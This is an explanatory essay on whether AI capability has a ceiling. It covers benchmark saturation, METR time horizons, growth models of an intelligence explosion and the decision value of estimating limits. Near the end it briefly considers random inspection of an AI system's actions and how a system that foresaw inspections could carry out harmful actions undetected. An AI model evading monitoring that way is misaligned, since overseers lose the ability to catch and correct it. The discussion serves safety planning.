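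The best AI system solved about 5 per cent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 98 per cent in its model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

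A graph of these scores will be flat from now on, but the hundreds of results OpenAI released the next month showed that mathematical ability was still improving.

Mistakes in a test can also create a false ceiling below 100 per cent, because a system loses marks for a right answer if the answer key is wrong. In June 2026 Epoch replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43, in an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The scores of 5 and 98 per cent therefore come from slightly different tests, but that can't explain such a large gap.

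A model's score also depends on the software around it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with specialised software that other developers couldn't use. Someone who saw only the first score could have mistaken a limit of the software for a limit of the model.

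METR's time horizon has no maximum score, since a task can be any length. But METR can measure a horizon only if it has enough tasks that are too long for the model. In May 2026 it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours.

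Long tasks are scarce because METR has to pay skilled people to complete them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 fell. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that for 29 per cent of the 228 tasks in the later set, the human completion time is only an expert's estimate. Among the longest tasks, only about five out of 30 have measured times, according to a statistician who works with METR, commenting on *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.

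The scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks which take two minutes, whereas difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A system that improved at a constant rate would move quickly from two-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks and then seem to slow down. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result shows that a bend in the graph could come from the tasks rather than from a change in AI progress.

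In November 2026, METR released updated results that include much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months. If these second-hand figures are right, the earlier 16-hour limit reflected the length of the old tasks rather than the models' ability.

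### Forecasts of a plateau

Many predictions that AI will level off are too vague to check. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, for example, predicted that AI would probably get no smarter than a very intelligent person who remembered all human knowledge, but it gave no date or measure.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months earlier, a claim that can be tested. They described the curve as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and not as a rigorous forecast, although the paper later appeared at a machine-learning conference under the firmer title *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

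The ceiling of a logistic curve is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 was released two months after the fitted curve's inflection point and had a horizon of a little over two hours in METR's original measurements, so the fitted ceiling must have been below about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that ceiling the same month the paper appeared. Metavert gives that model's horizon as about 12 hours, after METR corrected an earlier figure of 14.5 hours.

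The curve had fitted the past very well, with a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They chose their curve to minimise this error, whereas METR fitted the logarithms of the time horizons.

Their more complex model multiplies two S-curves, one for basic language models and one for the step-by-step reasoning that developers added in 2024. It put the second inflection point in June 2026 and predicted a plateau unless there was another breakthrough. The November reports of week-long tasks are evidence against this model too, but weaker evidence, because METR had changed its tasks by then.

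The idea behind the model is still useful, because a series of S-curves can look like a single exponential. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the air-speed record as an example. Propeller aircraft approached their limit, then jets took over and approached theirs, and the record has stood at about 3,500 kilometres an hour since engineers and governments lost interest in going faster. An engineer could have estimated the limit of each type of engine from its design, but could not have told from the record whether another type would follow.

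Ge and colleagues were also right that METR's data did not rule out a plateau. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four kinds of curve to the horizons known in early 2026, and all four matched the data about equally well. With steady exponential growth, sometime between 2031 and 2033 AI would complete tasks that take a person 125 years. With one form of accelerating growth, it would do so between 2028 and 2032. The curve with a ceiling almost never reached tasks that take a person even one month.

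A forecast that gives a reason for the slowdown is easier to judge. *METR Time Horizons*, another post from early 2026, calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up so much of the computing budget that it could no longer grow faster than the budget itself. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, but the forecast also covers 2027.

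Alexander suggests that people who have no such reason should by default expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. If AI's rapid progress began in 2019, this rule gives a 22 per cent chance that it ends within two years. But the answer depends heavily on the starting date. Someone who thinks the present trend began with reasoning models in 2024 would get 50 per cent.

Progress may also differ between kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks. He finds that, on real work inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than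 extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

Other evidence points towards faster progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR also investigated how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part most relevant to a ceiling.

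Naam's finding doesn't establish a ceiling either. Four months of slow growth on messy work would look much the same whether AI was near its limit there or developers had not yet found a good way to train for it.

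## What a ceiling changes in a forecast

A forecaster who can't find the ceiling in past data can still assume one and calculate what difference it makes. The result depends on how strongly progress feeds on itself, as it does in Good's intelligence explosion. Ord starts from an equation that economists often use for this kind of feedback:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>

*A* is the level reached so far, *k* sets the initial speed, and *r* determines how much a higher level speeds up further progress. Doubling *A* multiplies the speed by 2<sup>*r*</sup>.

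### How long each kind of growth takes

If *r* is negative, *A* rises more and more slowly, and if *r* is 0, it rises at a constant speed. If *r* is between 0 and 1, growth speeds up but stays slower than exponential. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is above 1, *A* grows to infinity by a fixed date in the formula, which mathematicians call a singularity.

The time needed to reach a level *L* follows directly. A small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/(*kA*<sup>*r*</sup>), and adding up these times from a starting level of 1 gives

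*t* = (*L*<sup>1−*r*</sup> − 1) / (*k*(1 − *r*))

or ln *L* / *k* when *r* is 1. When *r* is above 1, *L*<sup>1−*r*</sup> shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, so even an infinite level takes only 1/(*k*(*r* − 1)). In the table, *k* is 1 per year, so every curve starts at the same speed.

| *r* | Time to 1,000 | Time to 1 billion | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 years | 1 billion years | Never |
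| 0.5 | 61 years | 63,000 years | Never |
| 0.9 | 10 years | 69 years | Never |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 20.7 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 5.0 years | 8.7 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 0.999 years | 0.999999999 years | 1 year |

Jafari and colleagues prove that if a system always grows at least as fast as the equation gives for some *r* above 1, it reaches infinity no later than the formula's date. A real system's growth therefore need not follow the equation exactly.

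Ord shows how *r* could come out above 1, using a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1−β</sup>

Here *L* is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some work. The exponent β is positive, because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on *A* is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. But if AI does all the research and *A* is its efficiency, a given stock of computers supplies research labour in proportion to *A*, which raises the exponent to 1 + λ − β.

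If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.6, *r* is 1.1. If β is 0.8 instead, *r* is 0.9, and reaching a billion takes 69 years instead of about 9. Nobody can yet measure λ and β precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

Neither version puts a ceiling on *A*, which keeps rising even though ideas get harder to find at every level. Ord calls the lack of a ceiling a by-product of the simple formula, since slightly more flexible equations easily produce a plateau.

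### Two ceilings compared

Suppose the ceiling is either 1,000 or 1 billion times the starting level. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, exponential growth reaches the lower ceiling after 3 years and the higher one after 9, so a millionfold difference in the ceiling adds 6 years of growth.

With d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>2</sup> per year, the curve passes 1,000 just under nine hours before the end of the first year, and 1 billion about a thirtieth of a second before the end. Raising the ceiling a millionfold therefore delays reaching it by less than nine hours, whereas a 10 per cent error in *k* would move both dates by more than a month.

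Ord points out that growth can eventually outpace every exponential without ever reaching infinity, as it does when d*A*/d*t* = *A* ln *A*. If *t* is in years, *A* grows from 1,000 to 1 billion in about 1.1 years.

These calculations assume that growth continues at full speed until it hits the ceiling. Ord expects a more gradual slowdown, like that of a logistic curve, but this hardly changes the comparison. If the exponential growth rate is multiplied by the logistic factor 1 − *A*/*K*, the system reaches 90 per cent of the lower ceiling in just under 4 years and 90 per cent of the higher one in just under 10. If the growth rate is instead *A*<sup>2</sup> multiplied by the same factor, the system reaches 90 per cent of the lower ceiling about three days after the end of the first year, and 90 per cent of the higher one within a second of the end of that year.

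The ceiling also has little effect on the timing of early growth. In the exponential case, a logistic ceiling of 1,000 delays the first tenfold gain by less than two days. A forecaster can therefore ignore any ceiling that high when predicting the next tenfold gain, but not when predicting how capable the final system will be, where the two outcomes differ by a factor of a million.

As far as Ord knows, nobody in the field expects a real system to reach infinity, but a hyperbola could describe growth well until shortly before the ceiling.

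### Limits on speed

The nine-hour gap depends on the assumption that each improvement speeds up the next one immediately. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build another. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and argues that most models give it too little weight.

Suppose that progress follows the same *A*<sup>2</sup> rule, but a new system takes over the research only once every three months, so growth during each quarter depends on the level at its start. The level passes 1,000 after two years, twice as long as before, and passes 1 billion after two and a half. The time between reaching the two ceilings grows from nine hours to six months.

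With a fixed generation time, no growth law can reach infinity by a given date, because only a finite number of loops fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves that a singularity in such a model requires two things:

- The generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time.
- The gains must add up to infinity, although each gain can be smaller than the last.

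In 1985 Ray Solomonoff described a process that meets both conditions. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Computers would be about a thousand times faster after ten doublings and about a billion times faster after thirty, which would come about a day and a half later.

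But if every doubling takes at least a month, ten doublings take 51.5 months and thirty take 71.5, so growth reaches the higher ceiling 20 months after the lower one. With such a minimum, the ceiling again matters for how long growth lasts.

Ord thinks such a minimum is likely. An AI agent might improve the software around it in seconds, but this software is a small part of what makes a better AI researcher. Improving the first stage of a model's training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. AI may shorten all these times, but probably not to zero.

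Growth then depends on how much each loop adds. It settles into a straight line if each loop adds a fixed amount, or into a faster exponential if each adds a fixed percentage, which Ord finds quite plausible. He describes a possible sequence in which progress begins at the exponential rate of human research, speeds up as AI shortens the loop, continues at a steady machine-speed exponential, and levels off at the ceiling. Each tenfold increase in the ceiling lengthens the machine-speed phase by the same amount of time.

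Even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, society would get a decade of progress every year. The exponential would reach the first ceiling in less than 4 months instead of 3 years, and the second in less than 11 months instead of 9 years.

### An estimate of how far software could improve

Davidson and Houlden (2025) made the main attempt to put an estimated ceiling into a forecast, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by the research organisation Forethought. They consider what would happen once AI can do all AI research. They hold computing hardware fixed, so all the progress comes from better software, meaning the algorithms and data used to build AI. They assume that this software could still become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient (6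 to 16 powers of ten).

The estimate has two parts. The first is the gap in efficiency between the AI systems that take over the research and human learning. Carlsmith's figure for the brain, 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second, gives a rough illustration. At that rate, a person performs about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in thirty years. An AI system that needed 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP to learn as much would have to improve its efficiency by four powers of ten to match the brain.

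The second part is how far software could go beyond the brain, and no system yet exists that could be measured to find out. Davidson wrote in a comment on the study that he had interviewed various people about possible improvements, asked them to guess how large each might be, and had others review the results. One reviewer argued that further fundamental improvements might be possible, and Davidson included an allowance for them to avoid a conservative bias. He called the estimates of these limits "especially speculative".

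Davidson and Houlden then ran many simulations, drawing the ceiling and the other uncertain quantities at random from their ranges. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. A "year of progress" here means what the industry had recently achieved in a year from hardware and software together.

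If a year of progress is a tenfold gain in effective compute, the ceiling is 6 to 16 years of progress away. Even the lowest value is too high to prevent a gain of three years of progress. The chance of a gain that large depends almost entirely on how strong the feedback is.

The ceiling matters much more for a gain of ten years. If all values in the range are equally likely, 40 per cent of the simulations have a ceiling too low to allow that gain, however strong the feedback. The 20 per cent chance must then come from the other 60 per cent, so about a third of those exceed ten years. Knowing that the ceiling was more than 10 powers of ten away would therefore raise the forecast from 20 per cent to about 33 per cent.

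### Criticisms of the estimate

One critic thought the range for the ceiling was too narrow. Davidson agreed, and accepted that the uncertainty was much larger than the simulations allowed for and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. He noted that Lukas Finnveden had made a similar point.

A wider range could make some large explosions less likely, though. Extending it from 6–16 powers of ten to 1–21 would reduce the share of ceilings above 10 powers of ten from 60 to 55 per cent. But it would also allow gains beyond 16 powers of ten, which the original range ruled out.

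Another difficulty is that better software may need more hardware to be of any use. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms had improved much more for large training runs than for small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. Suppose capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising the quality from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to 1 million then adds nothing without more compute.

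If AI works even partly like this, an explosion that relies on software alone could stop far below the limits of software. Cunningham and colleagues also give a more optimistic explanation of Gundlach's finding. Hardware has been growing quickly, so researchers have had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale. If hardware stopped growing, they might look for methods that make better use of existing machines.

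Software research needs computers for experiments, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that limits on the growth of compute or data may slow software progress. But AI could still improve after software reached its limit if hardware could also improve. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops, which work through better software, better chip technology and the production of more chips.

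Even a correct figure for efficiency would not show how capable the resulting systems would be, because running more copies may not solve a problem that none of them understands. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticizes the standard model for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, lead author of the first GPT paper.

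### Ceilings in economic models

Economists have built more detailed models of AI research since then, but the ceiling plays little part in their main results. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback among several research fields with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the research in other sectors, growth reaches a singularity within six years.

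The predicted singularity is possible only if no ceiling stops the growth. A distant ceiling would rule it out but might hardly change the six-year date, because a hyperbolic curve makes most of its gains at the very end. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. That finding doesn't test the effect of a ceiling, because adding more of a scarce input can relieve a bottleneck without raising a ceiling.

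Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or hardware. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

1. The first is how much algorithms improve when research effort increases. Both have recently tripled each year, so this is about 1.
2. The second is how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable.
3. The third is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. They estimate this at 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. On this estimate, a tenfold improvement in algorithms adds about 15 points to the index.

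The second quantity must therefore be at least 1/6.5, so each additional point on the index has to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so the increase was about 9 per cent a point. The product of the two quantities is then a little under 0.6, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, but they also expect the effect of each point to grow.

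Cunningham and colleagues mention that a hard ceiling could keep capability from accelerating even if algorithms kept improving faster and faster. They leave a ceiling out of the calculation because the index has risen by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in compute, over a very wide range. That trend justifies ignoring a ceiling for now but doesn't rule one out.

If a nearby ceiling halved the third quantity to 3.25, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 31 per cent, instead of 15, for algorithms to keep accelerating. For capability to keep accelerating, the increase would have to be even larger, because each improvement in algorithms would add less capability than the one before. A distant ceiling would change neither figure today. Ord adds that measurements over a limited range can't show whether an explosion will happen, because the feedback may strengthen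 or weaken later.

Cunningham and colleagues consider ceilings on parts of the software. If the programs that carry out a chip's calculations already run at 50 per cent of the maximum efficiency, they can improve only twofold. Progress also slows if AI can improve only some of the steps in a process. Suppose two steps each use half the computing power. Making one of them a million times more efficient saves almost half the total, but improving that step further would save very little more. AI research could therefore speed up for a while and then stall, even if the software as a whole remained far from its limits.

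Rising difficulty can have the same effect without any ceiling. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. It finds that the time needed to develop each new system limits how fast progress can accelerate, and that increasing difficulty can later end the acceleration. If the acceleration ends early, a forecast of an explosion's size based on the distance to the ceiling would be far too high.

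## Why the question gets low priority, and the case for asking it

Davidson and Houlden included a ceiling in their forecast, but economists who have modelled AI research since then have mostly left it out. Forecasters' lists of research questions suggest what they would rather know.

### What forecasters want to know

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then respond again. They invited 32 experts, mostly in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting, and 15 replied. In the first round, they asked which questions researchers should prioritise and which important topics researchers neglect. They merged similar answers into a list, and 12 of the experts then scored questions from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

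| Question | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| How to validate forecasts of AI progress | 4.62 | 3.84 |
| How to use forecasts to inform decision-makers | 4.54 | 3.34 |
| How effective long-term forecasting can be | 4.10 | 2.13 |
| What to learn from long-range methods such as S-curves | 3.71 | 4.29 |
| Average of all questions | 3.83 | 3.35 |

Validating forecasts scored highest for importance, and long-term forecasting scored lowest for feasibility. The published list has no question on the limit of intelligence. The question about S-curves comes closest, because an S-curve has a ceiling.

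This is weak evidence that forecasters consider the limit unimportant, because nobody asked them to score it. One of them may even have suggested it, only for the organisers to merge the suggestion into a broader question. Also, only eight experts scored the importance of validation, so changing one score from 5 to 1 would have lowered the average from 4.62 to 4.12. They answered about two years before the release of ChatGPT. The scores do suggest that these experts saw long-term forecasting as worthwhile but impractical, since they rated its importance above average.

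A newer research agenda gives the limit more attention. Genewein and colleagues write that the relevant questions are how smart machines can get in principle and how quickly they will get smarter. One of the agenda's seven themes is the theory of superintelligence, including their bound through AIXI, which they expect to become more relevant as AI improves. Under this theme they ask which problems have good approximate solutions, and whether anyone can predict what an ASI will be unable to do. But under a separate theme on forecasting, they call for measurements such as the cost of computation, models that connect them, simulations and regular updates, and not for an estimate of the limit. Legg and Hutter, who developed much of the theory, helped to write the agenda, so other researchers may not give the theory the same priority.

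None of these researchers explains why forecasters give the limit so little attention, but four explanations are plausible. The limit may be so far above human ability that its exact position doesn't matter yet. Intelligence has no agreed unit, other constraints may stop progress before the limit does, and few decisions may depend on an estimate of it.

### Whether the limit is far away

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), deals with physical limits in a single paragraph. It cites Lloyd's calculation that computing power could not keep doubling every 18 months beyond about 2250. A looser limit, based on all the computation a civilisation could ever perform in an expanding universe, allows about 600 years of doubling. DeepMind's researchers are concerned with AI that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical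 tasks. They think such AI could plausibly arrive before 2030, so they don't expect either limit to affect when it arrives. Even if Lloyd's limit were a million times too high, the doubling could continue until about 2220.

But these are limits on the number of operations, and they don't show that the ceiling on ability is far away. For ability, DeepMind's researchers make a more modest assumption, which they call "no human ceiling". They assume that AI will not stop improving at a task once it matches the most capable person. They give three reasons:

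- AI already outperforms the best people at several tasks, including chess, Go and predicting the shapes of proteins.
- AI systems are becoming more general, so superhuman performance should spread to more tasks.
- DeepMind's researchers looked for a principled argument that progress would stop at the human level and did not find one.

The first reason is solid. The other two are weaker, because one extrapolates from a trend and the other depends on how thorough the search was, as the researchers acknowledge. All three concern whether AI can pass the human level, and none shows how far beyond it AI could go.

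In *Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio replied to a January 2022 newspaper article that predicted AI would be a billion times smarter than the human brain by the middle of the century. Bengio was confident that people could build machines smarter than themselves, since the brain is a machine and an artificial one could have more memory and fewer biases. But he thought it "far from certain" that such machines could be wildly more intelligent, partly because many computational problems become exponentially harder as they grow, although this may not hold for typical cases.

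The physical limits on computing hardware are distant, so hardware forecasters have good reason to ignore them for the next decade. That distance is a weaker reason to ignore the ceiling on ability, because nobody has shown that this ceiling is also distant.

### The missing unit

Ord notes that people who agree that intelligence is real and important still disagree about what it is. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, defines it as how efficiently a system learns new abilities. Suppose two students score 90 per cent in an exam, one after a week of study and the other after a year. They are equally good at the subject, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. A single figure for intelligence would also require agreement on how much weight to give each ability, such as mathematics or persuasion.

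Without a unit of intelligence, nobody could check an estimate of its limit. If a forecaster claimed that intelligence could reach 1,000 times the human level, no measurement could confirm or refute the claim. That makes the question unattractive to people who care most about validating forecasts.

Theory may not provide an answer either. Genewein and colleagues describe many of the known limits as "somewhat vacuous in practice", because approximate solutions are often good enough. A useful result would have to identify a problem that is hard to solve exactly and has no good approximate solution. They suspect that, for many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation can be is to find it and run it. If so, researchers could not calculate the ceiling for such a problem before somebody reached it.

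Intelligence has no unit, which is a good reason not to seek a single figure for it. But we can still estimate the ceiling for one task, because tasks have their own units. Meteorologists measure how many days ahead a forecast is useful, and a doctor can count how many patients recover.

### Other constraints

Greater intelligence may also stop helping long before a system reaches any limit on reasoning. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of fundamental limit on an ASI. Physics, computational complexity and logic account for three of them. The others arise when a system has to deal with the outside world:

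- **Real time.** An experiment takes as long as it takes unless a computer can simulate it accurately, which is difficult for living organisms, economies and the weather.
- **Physical manipulation.** Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible to make.
- **Ignorance.** A system never has complete information, and its measurements have limited precision.

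In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, recommends thinking about such limits in terms of the "marginal returns to intelligence" in each kind of work. He borrows the idea from economics, where the marginal return to an input is the extra output from adding a little more of it while everything else stays the same. For example, an extra farmhand is little use to a farm that has run out of land.

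Suppose that developing a drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of trials. An AI system that thinks ten times faster than people would cut the total from 10 years to 8.2, and one that thinks a thousand times faster would cut it to just over 8. Even an infinitely fast system would need the eight years of trials, so it would finish only about ten weeks sooner than the first system.

The calculation assumes the trials stay the same. A more intelligent system might find a blood test that shows after two years whether the drug will work, which would save far more time than faster thinking. Amodei accepts that intelligence can get around some constraints given enough time. To predict the gain, a forecaster would need to know which parts of the eight years are unavoidable.

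Constraints could also stop AI from improving. Genewein and colleagues discuss seven, including a shortage of good training data, the cost of chips and energy, and a deliberate slowdown by governments. They pair each one with developments that might overcome it. One constraint is that research tends to get harder as a field matures. Keeping up the historical growth in computing power, for example, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company that runs artificial researchers could have 18 times as many of them after about 15 months. The additional researchers would speed up only the thinking, because they would still have to wait for their experiments.

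Forecasters have good reason to study these constraints first, since a shortage of data could matter within a few years. But a constraint that no method can remove is part of the ceiling for a task. If eight years of trials were unavoidable, that would be the most important fact about how far AI could speed up drug development. This is a reason to estimate ceilings for particular kinds of work rather than a limit on pure reasoning.

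### What a decision needs

Many decisions about AI don't depend on how high the ceiling on intelligence is. DeepMind's safety plan, for example, needs only the assumption that AI can surpass people. The company's researchers conclude that they must find ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. They are developing "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge the work of other AI systems. They would have the same reason to start this research whether the ceiling was ten times the human level or a billion times.

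Other proposals are similar. Bengio argued that governments should start regulating AI immediately because nobody knows how fast it will advance. Ord lists possible restrictions on AI systems that improve their successors, including careful monitoring, a limit on how much capability may rise each month, and compulsory pauses at chosen capability levels. A regulator could apply any of these without knowing where progress would stop.

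An estimate of the ceiling can be worth little, as a simple example shows. Suppose a loss of 100 will happen unless the ceiling is low, meaning close to the human level, and a precaution costing 1 would prevent it. If the chance of a low ceiling is 5 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the expected loss without the precaution is 95, so the precaution is clearly worth its cost even without a better estimate.

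Someone who knew the ceiling exactly could skip the precaution in the 5 per cent of cases where it is unnecessary, which would lower the expected cost from 1 to 0.95. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth only 0.05. Learning whether a high ceiling is ten or a billion times the human level is worth nothing here, because the precaution is the right choice either way.

Real research would be worth even less than perfect knowledge. Suppose a study gives the right answer nine times out of ten, whether the ceiling is low or high. A result pointing to a low ceiling would raise the chance of one from 5 per cent to about 32 per cent. Skipping the precaution would still mean an expected loss of 68, so a sensible decision-maker would take the precaution anyway. The study is worth nothing because it can't change the decision. It would be useful only if it could raise the chance of a low ceiling above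 99 per cent.

### If a low ceiling is more likely

The result changes if a low ceiling is more probable or the precaution costs more. Genewein and colleagues note, for example, that deliberately slowing AI down might delay advances in medicine, climate science and the economy. The table gives the value of perfect knowledge for the original precaution and for one that costs 40, both of which prevent the same loss of 100.

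| Chance of a low ceiling | Value if the precaution costs 1 | Value if it costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.05 | 2 |
| 30 per cent | 0.3 | 12 |
| 50 per cent | 0.5 | 20 |
| 60 per cent | 0.6 | 24 |
| 80 per cent | 0.8 | 12 |
| 95 per cent | 0.95 | 3 |

Information is worth most when the options are equally good. For the expensive precaution, this is at a probability of 60 per cent, where the expected loss is 40 with or without it. At higher probabilities the decision-maker would skip the precaution anyway, so the information helps only if skipping it would be a mistake, which becomes less likely as the probability rises.

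An imperfect study also becomes useful. If the chance of a low ceiling is 50 per cent and the precaution costs 40, a study that is right nine times out of ten is worth 15, three-quarters of the value of perfect knowledge.

The probability of a low ceiling therefore matters a great deal, but nobody has a reliable estimate of it. In 2025, DeepMind's researchers found no principled argument for such a ceiling. A year later, Genewein and colleagues, most of them also at DeepMind, described a candidate, which Alexander Lerchner, one of the group, calls the "abstraction barrier". Today's AI learns mainly from concepts that people have already worked out and put into words. Suppose developers trained a model on as much text as today's models, but the text contained only the science known before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that the model could reach general relativity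 without concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism. Today's models might likewise master everything people understand and then struggle to go beyond it.

The barrier would apply to AI trained as it is now, but a system that learned directly from experiments might escape it. The barrier might also limit each system without limiting a large group of them. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI systems developers can run could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a company that could run 1,000 human-level systems could run almost 16 million three years later, and together they might achieve far more than any one of them.

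Genewein and colleagues consider it implausible that AI will stop exactly at the human level, because several obstacles would all have to prove insurmountable. With low confidence, they think it more likely that AI will either level off before it reaches AGI or pass through AGI to a weak form of ASI fairly smoothly. An early plateau that lasted decades would affect most decisions in the same way as a low ceiling.

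Many plans would then be wrong. DeepMind's researchers accept that much of their safety research would become less relevant if progress became very slow, but they expect their plan to "fail relatively gracefully" because the dangers would shrink too. A company that had borrowed heavily to build data centres for superhuman systems could go bankrupt.

The probability of a low ceiling also depends on the task. People who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that human persuaders are already near the ceiling should put the probability for persuasion far above 5 per cent. Whether to take an expensive precaution against superhuman persuasion could then be a close decision, and better evidence about that ceiling would be worth paying for.

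### When the height of a high ceiling matters

In the example, knowing which of two high ceilings was the real one had no value because the same precaution worked for both. Suppose instead that a simple monitoring system costs 1 and works only if the ceiling is moderately above the human level, while an elaborate one costs 10 and works at any level. The chance of a low ceiling is still 5 per cent, and a moderate ceiling and a very high one each have a 47.5 per cent chance.

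Without more information, the best choice is the elaborate system, at a cost of 10. Someone who knew the ceiling would choose no system, the simple one or the elaborate one accordingly, at an average cost of about 5.2. Knowing the ceiling is now worth about 4.8, almost 100 times as much as before, and most of that value comes from distinguishing the two high ceilings.

Planners can also make mistakes by assuming that there is no ceiling at all. Ord warns that people tacitly treat a superintelligence as omniscient, which matters because some defences are useless against an omniscient opponent but effective against one that is merely very intelligent. Suppose a company inspects one in every 100 of an AI system's actions, chosen at random, and that an inspection always recognises a harmful action. A system that could foresee every inspection would never be caught, but one that couldn't predict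 them would have less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through 500 harmful actions undetected. The company can see the value of random inspections without a figure for the system's intelligence, as long as it knows that the system can't predict them.

The height of the ceiling may matter most in a race. Ord points out that if AI speeds up its own development, the gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind could widen, which makes it more likely that the winner takes everything. Two developers might follow the same growth curve three months apart and face the same ceiling. If that growth is exponential at tenfold a year, the leader's system stays about 1.8 times as capable as the rival's, however high the ceiling is.

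If growth instead follows d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>2</sup> per year from a starting level of 1, the leader's advantage in capability depends almost entirely on the ceiling. When the leader reaches a ceiling of 10, its system is 3.5 times as capable as the rival's. With a ceiling of 1,000, it is about 250 times as capable, and with a ceiling of 1 billion, about 250 million times. In every case, the rival reaches the same ceiling three months later. A government deciding how much to worry about a three-month lead would need to know roughly how high the ceiling was, even if it was certain that the ceiling was far above the human level.
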